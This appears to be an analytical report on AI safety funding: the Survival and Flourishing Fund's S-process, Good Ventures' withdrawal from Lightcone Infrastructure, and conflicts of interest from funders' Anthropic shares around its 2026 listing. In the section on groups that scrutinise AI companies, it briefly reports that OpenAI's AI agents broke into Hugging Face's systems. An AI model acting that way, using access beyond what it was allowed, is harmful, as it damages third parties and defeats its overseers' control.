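A representative of the fund replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and could divide the rest among themselves. The representative added that the software keeps every edit, so the fund could restore the lost notes. Mowshowitz, who took part in the same round, thought the specific criticisms were valid but viewed the fund positively overall. Even the critic guessed that the grants achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. The evidence that the process was overloaded is strong, since recommenders with different views of the fund agreed about it. The estimate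 of the grants' value is only one person's guess, made before the donors had made their decisions.

Grants can change sharply from one year to the next. The Center for Applied Rationality, which received $150,000 for its workshops in 2025, got $5,000 in 2026. New recommenders may give a rejected group another chance, but they also make it hard for a funded group to count on further money when hiring.

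Tallinn also agreed to fund three theme rounds in 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement (technologies people could use to improve their own bodies and minds). Each round was to have its own expert recommenders and $2 million to $4 million in grants. The fund planned to announce the results by the end of November and pay the grants by the end of March 2027.

The theme rounds are meant to reach groups that had little chance in earlier rounds, but AI is still prominent in them. The organisers are especially interested in how AI relates to climate and animals, and they present self-enhancement as a way for people to keep pace with AI. The three rounds would distribute an estimated $12 million at most, less than a fifth of the main round's total.

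### How far the method spreads judgement

The S-process exposes Tallinn to opinions he would not otherwise hear. For example, critics of AI's social effects sat on the Fairness Track, and a laboratory for responsible AI at Cornell University received $170,000 entirely on their recommendation. But Tallinn helps choose the recommenders, decides how much each one's opinion counts, sets the budget and approves the grants.

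Tallinn also tends to draw on people he already knows. Nathan Labenz, a Main Track recommender in 2025, interviewed him on stage in the *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* and mentioned that they had first met eight years before that. Three of the six recommenders named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) served on the same tracks again in 2025. Some continuity is useful because experienced recommenders understand the curves better, but it also gives recommenders who want to return a reason to avoid disappointing the donor.

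The critic of the 2026 round argued similarly in *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* that recommenders compete for a share of the donor's money, so they have an incentive to say what he wants to hear and to recommend what he will be happy to fund. Habryka replied that the problem is worse at foundations, because their staff share a reputation and so present a united front to the donor, whereas recommenders with different worldviews criticise one another's evaluations.

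Habryka is probably right about proposals on which Tallinn has no firm opinion, because open disagreement will expose weak arguments. But when Tallinn's opinion is well known, as it is on whether governments should slow AI down, competition gives every recommender the same reason to favour his view.

The competition would be easier to trust if Tallinn could judge recommenders by their results. The fund practises "hits-based giving", which accepts many failures for a few great successes, yet it says it generally does not track what recipients do after a grant (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). Tallinn may follow some recipients himself, but without systematic records a persuasive recommender can look as good as one who picks well.

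Recipients get a lot of freedom. Nearly all the 2025 grants were general support for an organisation or one of its projects, so the fund influenced agendas mainly by choosing among applicants. Its recommenders serve for a few months, so they cannot recruit founders for new organisations, which Coefficient Giving does. But the fund by default requires 2026 recipients to release their intellectual property for anyone to use, and the critic reports that it tried to limit the share of money going to advocacy.

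Because recommenders have other jobs, they can criticise the fund more openly than a foundation's staff usually could. One reader of *SFF is very suboptimal* could not recall a foundation's grantmaker ever publishing anything like it. But another recommender from the same round wrote that the fund had suggested they wait to write about their biggest concern until it settled a policy in September.

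Tallinn was the only donor to the main round until Dustin Moskovitz joined in 2026. Tallinn gave about $34 million that year, roughly the same as the year before. The two donors do not always agree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $69,000 from Tallinn and $339,000 from Moskovitz for the Center for Open Science, and $207,000 from Tallinn and $155,000 from Moskovitz for the Center on Long-Term Risk. If Tallinn rejects an applicant, Moskovitz can now fund it through the same process. This protects unpopular groups better than any change to the algorithm could have when Tallinn alone had the final say.

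## Good Ventures and Lightcone Infrastructure: a main funder withdraws

Moskovitz's foundation stopped supporting Lightcone Infrastructure, which wrote the S-process software, two years before he joined the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. Lightcone's oldest project is the LessWrong forum, and its most expensive is Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that it bought for $16.5 million and renovated for about $6 million. *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* describes seven buildings, which Lightcone rents to all kinds of groups for roughly $100 to $250 per person per day, with discounts for projects it considers good for the world. Oliver Habryka filled the campus with nooks that seat at most about eight people, so that big gatherings break up into small conversations.

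Open Philanthropy had paid for much of Lightcone's work. It reports that it began with $300,000 in general support for LessWrong. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* lists a further $4.5 million over two years, awarded in September 2022, and mentions LessWrong and the Berkeley office that Lightcone later closed.

Open Philanthropy began to pull back well before Good Ventures announced anything. Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure — General Support (2023)* dates the next award, $2.96 million over two years, to October 2023. According to Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023*, $2.59 million of this was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The other $370,000 was an exit grant for the rest of Lightcone's work, like the one that ended Open Philanthropy's general support for the Center for Applied Rationality in 2020. Habryka says Open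 Philanthropy refused to fund the other projects after six months of delays, and before anyone had asked him what they would cost.

### The June 2024 announcement

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" and, by default, would not enter new causes in the near term. The areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of any one programme, and it still planned to increase its giving overall. It explained that rapid expansion had overstretched its leaders. It added that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision, which did not reflect on the value of the recipients' work.

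Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, apologised to the recipients for the "negative surprise" and for his organisation's part in not anticipating it better. He called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophes. He warned that staff would face a higher bar for any grant that might take up much of Good Ventures' attention.

The affected recipients heard privately before the public did, Lightcone by email. The announcement did not list the affected areas. Berger gave one example, research on whether digital minds could matter morally, which his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. Readers worked out others from what recipients told them, including the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and building the rationalist community, the people around LessWrong.

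### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz answered critics at length in the online discussion of the announcement, from an account he has since deleted. He wrote that every area he funded required not only money but also energy, attention, stress and political influence, which were "more finite than capital". He gave insect welfare as one example. The sums were small, but after long thought he was still not convinced that it deserved money that could go to chickens, cows or pigs. He had deferred to his advisers on such questions "until it became too much".

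Moskovitz also thought he could not escape responsibility for what recipients did. In 2019 Open Philanthropy funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney, in unrelated work. People in the city blamed Moskovitz even though he had not voted for Boudin, and a public clarification helped only a little. For this reason he wanted more donors, who could fund the areas he was leaving and make and defend the decisions themselves.

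This did not always mean he thought the work was bad. For example, he believed digital minds deserved moral concern and said the field needed little money. But he worried that funding it would encourage people to think AI safety was about machines waking up and turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films, when that is only one of many ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

Moskovitz's objection to the rationalist community was more personal. Its members value "decoupling", which means judging an idea separately from its holder's other opinions. He thought this had become a kind of purity test, and that the community welcomed people with extreme opinions if they were right about one unpopular thing. He no longer wanted to be responsible for it, "even if it seems to have positive EV", meaning even if his money was probably doing good.

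Manifest 2024, a conference held at Lighthaven that June, sharpened the dispute. It was organised by the people behind Manifund and the prediction-market site Manifold, and drew criticism because some attendees had promoted racist ideas, including claims about inborn differences between races. Someone defended the rationalists by arguing that Manifest was no more their event than effective altruism's. Moskovitz replied that rationalists actively made room for such people, even at events run by others. He did not want to wake up again to find that someone he loathed had been given a stage and that "I paid for the platform".

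Manifest's organisers say they never received money from Open Philanthropy, so if Moskovitz did pay for the platform, he did so through the venue, Lighthaven. Lightcone Infrastructure named Manifest among the programmes that had benefited most from Lighthaven.

Manifest probably did not cause the withdrawal. Open Philanthropy had made its exit grant for most of Lightcone's work eight months earlier, and Good Ventures also stopped funding shrimp welfare, which was unrelated to the row about racism. The conference seems more likely to have confirmed an opinion Moskovitz already held.

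He objected when people summarised all this as concern about public relations. One observer thought this summary missed the obvious possibility that he considered racism wrong and did not want to fund it. Both motives appear in his comments. He worried about retribution for his political work, but a person can also refuse to fund a platform for people he despises even if nobody would find out.

### Were Open Philanthropy's staff free to disagree?

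Habryka later argued in a podcast interview that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. According to Habryka, a project had to be good and obviously pose little risk to the donor's reputation, and staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

If he is right, the rule would exclude many harmless projects. Suppose ten good projects look awkward at first, but careful investigation would show that only two are likely to embarrass the donor. Staff can fund the other eight if they are able to explain their findings to the donor, but otherwise they will fund none of the ten.

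The hosts warned listeners that the episode was "pretty one sided". They had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it sent a written response instead, and they read it aloud at the end.

Berger's public comments support part of Habryka's account. Some months before the exits, Berger wrote that Tuna and Moskovitz were becoming more involved, and that some decisions his staff would once have made alone would now reflect the couple's views. In the discussion of the announcement, Habryka predicted that staff would say they could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but said that whether the change was huge was a matter of judgment. He also pointed out that staff had never had complete freedom, since every grant went through review.

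Moskovitz came close to confirming the mechanism himself. He had first tried to remove individual problems "with a scalpel", but found that his impression of a grant when he approved it did not predict whether it would cause trouble. He did not have time to get to know every recipient, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to rely on it. So he used broad rules, knowing they would exclude some valuable work.

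The best evidence about Lightcone itself comes from Eli Rose, who had worked on several of its grants at Open Philanthropy. Rose wrote that Good Ventures left the field before his team had decided whether to continue funding Lightcone, or how much to give. He thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety, but he did not know what the team would have decided. He guessed that the returns on extra money would diminish faster there than at many other recipients, because users write most of a forum's content. His account confirms that Good Ventures made the decision before the staff could, but it does not confirm Habryka's view that Lightcone would otherwise have kept its funding.

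LessWrong did well on Open Philanthropy's own rough measure of cost-effectiveness. After its 2020 survey of people in the field, Open Philanthropy divided several organisations' costs by a score for how much they had helped respondents do valuable work. Each point cost $46 at LessWrong, $88 at 80,000 Hours and $273 at the Center for Applied Rationality. Only SPARC, the summer school for gifted teenagers, did better, at $9. Rose considered the method broadly sensible but rough, and bad at detecting harm.

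Habryka also claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund anything even close to right of centre in American politics. A senior figure in effective altruism replied, "This is false," without elaborating. Others mentioned a centre-right Norwegian think tank, grants to the libertarian-leaning Niskanen Center for work on immigration, and a 2021 grant to a criminal-justice project at the American Conservative Union. These are not very good counterexamples. The 2021 grant came before the change Habryka was describing, and supporting the Norwegian group is unlikely to embarrass a donor to American Democrats.

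### The partial reopening

On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would again consider grants for work on digital minds. It would also consider "a wider range" of right-of-centre AI policy work and, case by case, a few smaller areas such as research on humanity's long-term strategy. The wording suggests that Habryka was right that Good Ventures had restricted funding for right-of-centre work, but perhaps wrong that the restriction was absolute.

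Open Philanthropy did not consider this a huge change, because it was already finding other donors for such work. The update did not mention invertebrates, wild animals or the rationalist community. At the end of the year, Habryka reported that Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, still appeared unable to recommend grants to Lightcone.

Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI early in 2026 makes the withdrawal harder to interpret. MIRI is as central to the rationalist community as any organisation, and Lightcone had just helped it publicise a book. Moskovitz may object less to the community's ideas about AI than to paying for places where anyone might speak. MIRI decides what it publishes, whereas forums and conference venues exist to host what other people say.

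### How Lightcone stayed open

By the end of 2024, Habryka estimated that Lightcone could count on about a sixth of its former institutional funding. Its large funders had been FTX's Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The first two no longer funded it, and because of the FTX settlement, Tallinn was paying only half of what SFF recommended. That would leave about a sixth if the three had once contributed equally.

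The estimate is very rough. Good Ventures' announcement was not the main cause of the cuts, because Lightcone had already reduced its annual spending from $8 million to $3 million during 2023. Individual donors helped it through that year, including Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who gave $1 million each, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who gave $100,000.

At the end of 2024 Lightcone published this forecast of a year's costs:

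| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Six core staff | $1.40m |
| Lighthaven upkeep | $1.60m |
| Lighthaven mortgage | $1.00m |
| Other staff, software and hosting | $0.45m |
| Less income from Lighthaven | −$2.55m |
| **Needed from donors** | **$1.90m** |

Open Philanthropy's last award for LessWrong and new projects was about $1.3 million a year. If Good Ventures had allowed a renewal at the same rate, that money could have covered about two-thirds of this gap. Lightcone also owed a $1 million interest payment that it had postponed, so it asked the public for $3 million. It had raised just over $2.1 million when the appeal closed in January 2025. That was enough to avoid the closure or severe cuts that Habryka had expected if Lightcone raised less than $2 million.

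Habryka had originally expected Lighthaven to lose $1 million a year, but in 2025 it lost about $400,000, earning $3.2 million against costs of $3.6 million, including interest. LessWrong and the other projects cost another $1.7 million. With the postponed interest, Lightcone needed $3.1 million from donors that year and received almost exactly that, some of it from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, a smaller grantmaker.

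Lighthaven also relied heavily on one customer, the AI safety training programme MATS, which paid about $1.2 million in 2025, more than a third of Lighthaven's revenue that year, and then decided to move to its own building. Habryka still expected revenue to rise slightly in 2026, because most other customers paid more per day than MATS. Many of Open Philanthropy's recipients have used Lightcone's services, so some of Good Ventures' money probably still reaches Lightcone as rent.

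LessWrong has no similar way to support itself. Habryka calculated that advertising would bring in about $2 for every thousand views. With 20 million views a year, that would be about $40,000, but the site costs more than $1 million to run.

When Lightcone made its next appeal, in late 2025, it had enough money for less than a month. Habryka wrote that he expected to close the organisation and sell Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. It needed $2 million to carry on as before and hoped for $3 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to add 12.5 cents to each dollar donated, up to $325,000. Lightcone had applied for a rate of 25 cents, but Tallinn's deduction halved it.

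By June 2026 the donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155, just above the level at which Habryka expected to close and about $543,000 below a normal year's needs. The total may have been higher, because some large donors give cryptocurrency or shares directly. Lighthaven was still holding events that September, when Thornton (2026) described an evening among its guests in *Public hands*, for the *Oakland Review of Books*.

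Lightcone now depends on many individual donors instead of a few institutions, and it works hard to please them. A gift of $1,000 earns a T-shirt, $2,000 a plaque, and $20,000 a gazebo or meeting room named after the donor. None of these donors could close Lightcone by withdrawing, but raising money this way takes a lot of work. Habryka's 2025 appeal, for example, ran to more than 13,000 words.

### What ended and what found other money

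Lightcone's clearest loss was its work on tools for other donors. Habryka says he stopped working on Lightspeed Grants, Lightcone's own grant round, largely because Open Philanthropy ended its support for everything except LessWrong. He also says Lightcone did less of this kind of work in 2025 mainly because it lacked money. Both cutbacks followed more from the 2023 decision than from the 2024 announcement. The loss was temporary, since Lightcone Commons, a platform much like the one Habryka wanted to build, opened in 2026.

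LessWrong kept running. Lightcone also designed websites for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of very powerful AI, for MIRI's book and for a report on reforming the Democratic Party. These jobs brought in some income, but the *AI 2027* team paid about $100,000, less than Lightcone spent on salaries for the work. Habryka chose these projects because he thought they would influence how people responded to AI, so they are weak evidence that losing a funder pushed Lightcone towards commercial work.

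The Democratic report's team added a disclaimer that they did not endorse Lightcone's other activities or its philosophy. Lightcone's reputation evidently worried some clients as well as Moskovitz.

Other areas that Good Ventures left had mixed success in finding new funding. It had supported much of the recent work on invertebrates and wild animals at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. McCaleb's Navigation Fund agreed to pay for Rethink Priorities' insect research until the end of 2026, but several months after the exits the organisation's other invertebrate and wild-animal projects had no secure funding. It had found some money for research on digital minds, but no long-term commitment. Good Ventures wanted these areas to have a broader set of donors, but another technology entrepreneur's foundation had mostly taken over its role in funding insect work.

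It is difficult to establish whether people also began avoiding subjects that Good Ventures might dislike. Habryka told Moskovitz that they had. Moskovitz trusted Habryka's knowledge of the people involved over his own and accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect", which he said he had not intended and would try to reduce. This is an unusual admission from a donor, but it is based on Habryka's account. Habryka also predicts that the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund will avoid Lightcone under its new leaders.

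Some of this caution predates the exits. In October 2022, before FTX collapsed and while money was plentiful, Habryka wrote that several influential people had recently asked him to remove posts from LessWrong or threaten their authors. The posts were about OpenAI's attitude to safety, the use of gene drives against malaria, and technologies for increasing human intelligence. He thought the requests were mostly about reputation. The exits gave people in this field another reason to be nervous about controversial subjects. A recipient's account of a specific project dropped for fear of Good Ventures would be much better evidence that the exits made people more cautious.

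### What a dominant donor owes

Moskovitz and Tuna had a strong case for leaving. It was their money, and they were giving away more of it each year. One commenter observed that Moskovitz gave more to the commenter's favourite causes than anyone else on Earth, yet got most of the complaints. Another argued that projects do better with funders who wholeheartedly believe in them. A donor embarrassed by a recipient will probably defend it poorly, and may leave at a worse moment.

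The case for special duties on a departing donor depends on the donor's size. A group that loses a small donor can turn to others, but when a dominant donor leaves a field, every group in it has to look for new money at the same time, and few other donors know the subject. A commenter compared this to mass layoffs in the United States, where employers have to give longer notice because so many people will be competing for the same jobs.

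Habryka thought Open Philanthropy was also to blame for the lack of alternative funders. He said its staff had discouraged him from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, which could have helped other donors give money. Moskovitz was sorry to hear it and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. He had seen FTX's arrival as the start of a field with many funders, and its collapse had left him preoccupied with the problem.

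Someone objected that Tallinn was already giving, so paying for his fund's software would not have added a donor. Habryka replied that Lightspeed was meant to attract new ones. Later events support both of them. The S-process attracted a second large donor to its main round in 2026, but that donor was Moskovitz, who was already giving through Good Ventures.

A dominant donor could also leave by giving recipients or regrantors an endowment. Moskovitz had once proposed this, but his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible for whatever the money funded. Given the Boudin affair, they were probably right. Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute led to a similar problem, and he publicly objected to campaigns that his money had made possible.

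Good Ventures met most of the duties it could reasonably be said to have. It told recipients first, apologised, and made clear it was not condemning their work. Lightcone was less than a year into a two-year grant. Good Ventures did much worse at helping other donors take over. It hoped they would, but did not publish a list of what it would stop funding, and Moskovitz declined to discuss specific decisions because he thought more information would only give critics more to attack. A short list would have caused him little trouble compared with the argument that followed, and would have shown other donors where their money was needed.

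The breadth of the rule is also hard to defend. Good Ventures considered AI safety its most important work, and many AI safety researchers published on LessWrong. Moskovitz had good reason not to review every awkward grant himself, but he could have let Open Philanthropy's staff bring him three or four exceptions a year. Rose's team could then at least have finished deciding whether LessWrong should be one.

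## Anthropic shares and the groups that scrutinise AI companies

Many existential-risk groups depend on donations from Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who were also early investors in Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they wanted AI safety to come first. It is now a leading AI developer, so AI safety groups have to judge its models and conduct. Some of those groups rely on funding that may grow when Anthropic's shares rise.

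### Who bought the shares

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, the nonprofit now called Macroscopic, also invested. The people or organisations behind four of today's AI safety funders therefore owned part of Anthropic almost from the start. FTX invested $500 million the following year, while its Future Fund was paying for AI safety research. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which helped repay customers.

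Moskovitz had donated to OpenAI and fallen out with its leaders as it became more commercial. He was a board observer at Anthropic, attending meetings without a vote. In early 2025 he and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling them. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes an article reporting that their spokesman confirmed the move to The New York Times but would not name the nonprofit.

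The newspaper said only that the stake would be worth billions of dollars. In a post on X, Bass (2026), a critic of AI safety groups, claimed that Good Ventures held the shares and that their value had grown from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. These figures are unconfirmed, and the second may be just the first scaled up by the growth in Anthropic's valuation. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026, almost 16 times as much, and Bass's second figure is about 15 times the first. An early investor's percentage shrinks whenever a company issues new shares, so even if the $500 million is right, the later figure is probably somewhat too high.

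The OpenAI Foundation, another large funder of AI safety, has a larger and more direct interest in an AI company. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in 2025, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). It also appoints OpenAI's board. A group that took the foundation's money and examined OpenAI would be judging a company that its funder controls.

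### What Anthropic's stock-market listing promised

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that the offering comprised 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion.

KQED put the company's value at a record $1.5 trillion, which seems to be based on the opening price of $111.50. The 13.4 billion shares outstanding were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offering price. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the price had fallen to $88.30 by the end of the second day. A charity that had planned around the opening price would have had to lower its expectations by about a fifth.

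Anthropic and its staff have promised to give away a lot of this wealth.

| Promise | Share of the company | Value at $83 a share | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% | about $55bn | Planned, with no recipients named by 21 October |
| Co-founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | about 10% | $112bn | Voluntary and revocable |
| Employees' gifts and company matching | 5% or a little more | at least $55bn | Some gifts made, but lock-ups delay many others |

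The last row is an inference. Anthropic says the three promises together cover roughly a fifth of its shares, so the portion from employees and matching should be that total minus the other two.

According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund would start with 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved. The board could then add another 2% each time the company's value rose by 50% above a set baseline. Anthropic chose to make the fund a limited liability company that it wholly owns. Unlike a private foundation, such a company does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or publish its tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, told AFP that decisions would stay with Anthropic and transparency would be voluntary. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and not to use its shares for lobbying or political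 giving. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund.

The co-founders' pledge is larger and less certain. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing with the securities regulator describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable, and doesn't specify when the founders will give or to whom. The $80 billion in the title and the $112 billion in later reports are estimates for the same shares. The seven founders own about 1.69 billion shares, 80% of which is 1.35 billion. The lower estimate uses the share price from Anthropic's last private funding round, a little under $59, and the higher one uses $83.

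Employees' gifts are the closest to becoming spendable money. Anthropic matches their gifts of equity with non-voting shares. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that early hires had a three-to-one match. An early employee who gave 1,000 shares would therefore have sent 4,000 to charity, worth $332,000 at the offering price. Roughly half of the staff take part. Issuing new shares for charity reduces other shareholders' stakes, and The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reports that Anthropic had to record a non-cash expense for its giving.

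### When the money could arrive

Lock-up agreements stop most insiders from selling immediately after a listing. At Anthropic they release the shares in stages.

| Date | Most shares released |
|---|---|
| First day of trading | 315 million, held by staff and other non-founder insiders |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
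| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

More shares are released after each set of quarterly results. The agreements restrict gifts as well as sales, and KQED reports that many employees cannot give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

The terms of the first release also show how much the staff own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that this release was limited to 10% of the locked securities of non-founder directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees. The limit came to about 316 million shares, so this group has around 3.2 billion, nearly twice as many as the founders. At $83 each, they would be worth about $260 billion, though some are options that people must pay to exercise. If the group gave 1% of that to AI safety, the $2.6 billion would be more than all the field's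 funders together expect to give in 2026.

But none of the three promises reserves anything for existential risk. The only use of the fund that Anthropic discussed at any length was helping workers who lose out to AI. It said its own research on AI safety would stay inside the company. One co-founder plans to give to a federal savings programme for children. The charities preparing for the windfall include groups that send cash to poor households or study the welfare of wild animals. Many of the founders and staff have ties to effective altruism, so AI safety will probably receive a good deal of the money. Nobody outside the company can say how much, so a group that hires staff in expectation of it is taking a risk.

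### The groups that live on this money now

In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That is about half of the more than $70 million that Coefficient Giving has recommended for the laboratory. Coefficient Giving has also awarded $160 million to Resolution, another AI safety group, though $52 million of that is conditional.

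Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. That forecast covers every cause, and most of the money may go to causes other than AI safety. Stan is still right about the trend. If AI safety groups expand to match the new money, they will be more exposed to AI companies' share prices than they were when most of their funding came from fortunes made at Facebook and Skype.

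Accusations of bias have centred on METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which collects money from several donors. Bass claims that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", arguing that organisations that fund METR get their own money from Good Ventures, whose assets are mostly Anthropic shares. Even if this is all correct, it would show only that METR is exposed to Anthropic's share price, which is a much weaker tie than being paid by the company.

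### The conflict of interest, and a worked example

Critics of these groups argue that they have a conflict of interest. Each group publishes judgments about an AI company while taking money from a funder who owns shares in it. A harsh judgment could lower the share price, which would leave the funder with less to give, and the group might then receive less. Critics do not have to prove that anyone has softened a finding, because a conflict of interest exists as soon as the people making a judgment stand to lose by being honest.

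Anthropic applies a similar standard to its own oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint most of the company's board, is meant to consist of "financially disinterested trustees", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). If that standard is right for the trustees, it ought to apply to people who judge the company from outside too.

How much a recipient has at stake depends on the funder's other assets and existing commitments. For example, a funder might have $20 billion, including $8 billion of Anthropic shares, and give away 5% of its assets each year. If the shares lost half their value, its annual giving would fall from $1 billion to $800 million.

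| | Before the fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic shares | $8bn | $4bn |
| Other assets | $12bn | $12bn |
| Giving each year | $1bn | $800m |
| Already promised to recipients | $600m | $600m |
| Left for new grants and renewals | $400m | $200m |

The funder is only 20% poorer, but it has half as much to spend on new grants and renewals. A group with a $10 million budget, $7.5 million of it from this funder, would lose nothing for now if its grant had another year to run. If the grant were up for renewal and the funder spread the cuts evenly, the group would lose $3.75 million, more than a third of its budget. It could look for the money elsewhere, but a share-price fall of this size would probably also hit other AI companies and other donors.

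The same figures suggest that the group has little financial reason to soften its findings about Anthropic. If one of its reports lowered the share price by 1%, the funder would lose $80 million and cut its annual giving by $4 million. The group would lose $30,000 if the funder spread that cut across all its grants, or $75,000 if it spread the cut across only the new ones. Few managers would suppress a finding to save less than 1% of their budget, and a report that exposed a serious danger might well attract new donors.

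The funder, however, has $80 million at stake. The more plausible danger is therefore that the funder would resent the report, or that the group would expect it to. Moskovitz accepted that Good Ventures' exits had a similar chilling effect. An evaluator could worry about its funder's resentment even if the funder had sold all its shares.

An exceptional report could also move the price by much more than 1%, so a group has the strongest incentive to keep quiet about its most important findings. If an evaluator found a danger so serious that governments stopped Anthropic from selling its best model, the shares might fall by half, and the group would face the loss in the first example.

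### What would weaken the conflict

Because Tuna and Moskovitz moved their shares into a nonprofit, they gain nothing personally if Anthropic does well. This answers the accusation of greed but does not remove the conflict of interest, because people who want to do good with money usually want more of it. The effect on AI safety groups depends on what the nonprofit funds. A fall in the shares would not affect Redwood directly if the nonprofit pays for malaria nets, but if it pays for AI safety, the groups' budgets depend on Anthropic as much as before. The couple could settle the question by naming the nonprofit, and their refusal to do so lets critics like Bass assume the worst.

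Selling the shares and buying a broad mix of investments would be a more complete remedy. But a foundation that did this during 2025 would have missed most of the rise in Anthropic's value and had less to give its recipients. The funder has to decide whether the extra money is worth the damage to their credibility. It probably is for a malaria charity, because the source of its funding is unlikely to make people doubt that mosquito nets work, but an evaluator's work is much less useful if people don't believe it.

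A funder could instead set up a firewall between the people who manage its investments and those who choose its grants. This would stop an investment manager from pressing grantmakers to treat Anthropic favourably. But grantmakers would still know about the stake, which The New York Times has reported, and could look up the share price. A stricter rule would let only people with no link to the shares decide grants to groups that evaluate Anthropic.

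Even that would leave the personal ties. Two of the four technical advisers who helped Open Philanthropy evaluate MIRI in 2016, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, later co-founded Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy for years, is married to another co-founder, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. That November Joe Carlsmith, who had led a research team at Open Philanthropy, left to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says he showed the announcement to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself. In a small field people will move between funders and companies, and many join Anthropic because they hope to make it safer. But a grantmaker who may one day want a job there, or whose friends already have one, has a reason to go easy on the company,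 whatever the rules on investments.

### Have recipients gone easy on Anthropic?

The funders' behaviour is the best evidence against the charge, since neither Moskovitz nor Tallinn is acting like an investor trying to protect a stake. On the day of the listing, Moskovitz said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, which would probably lower the value of the shares. Earlier in the year he gave $10 million to MIRI, which campaigns against the AI race, and Tallinn has funded MIRI too.

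People who work closely with these donors also criticise Anthropic in public. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has helped distribute Tallinn's money as a recommender, went through the company's filing line by line. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the filing was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and barely mentioned existential risk.

General criticism of the AI race, however, is weak evidence that evaluators treat companies even-handedly. A demand that every company slow down would hurt Anthropic no more than its rivals, whereas a finding that Claude is more dangerous than OpenAI's best model would hurt Anthropic in particular. An evaluator would find that result harder to publish if its funder owned Anthropic shares.

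A funder's shares in Anthropic could also make a group too harsh on the company's competitors. Redwood investigated OpenAI while relying on grants from an organisation whose main donors had invested in Anthropic. There is no sign that this affected its work, and OpenAI chose Redwood, presumably knowing who funded it. But if Redwood had severely criticised OpenAI, the company could have cited those donors to question its findings. The best protection would be for the group to publish its tests and raw results, so that anyone could check whether it had treated the two companies alike.

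Evaluators, however well funded, also can't properly test an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access. A company that disliked a report could give the evaluator less access to the next model or less time with it, and outsiders might not notice. For a group such as METR, this risk is probably a stronger reason for caution than the share price.

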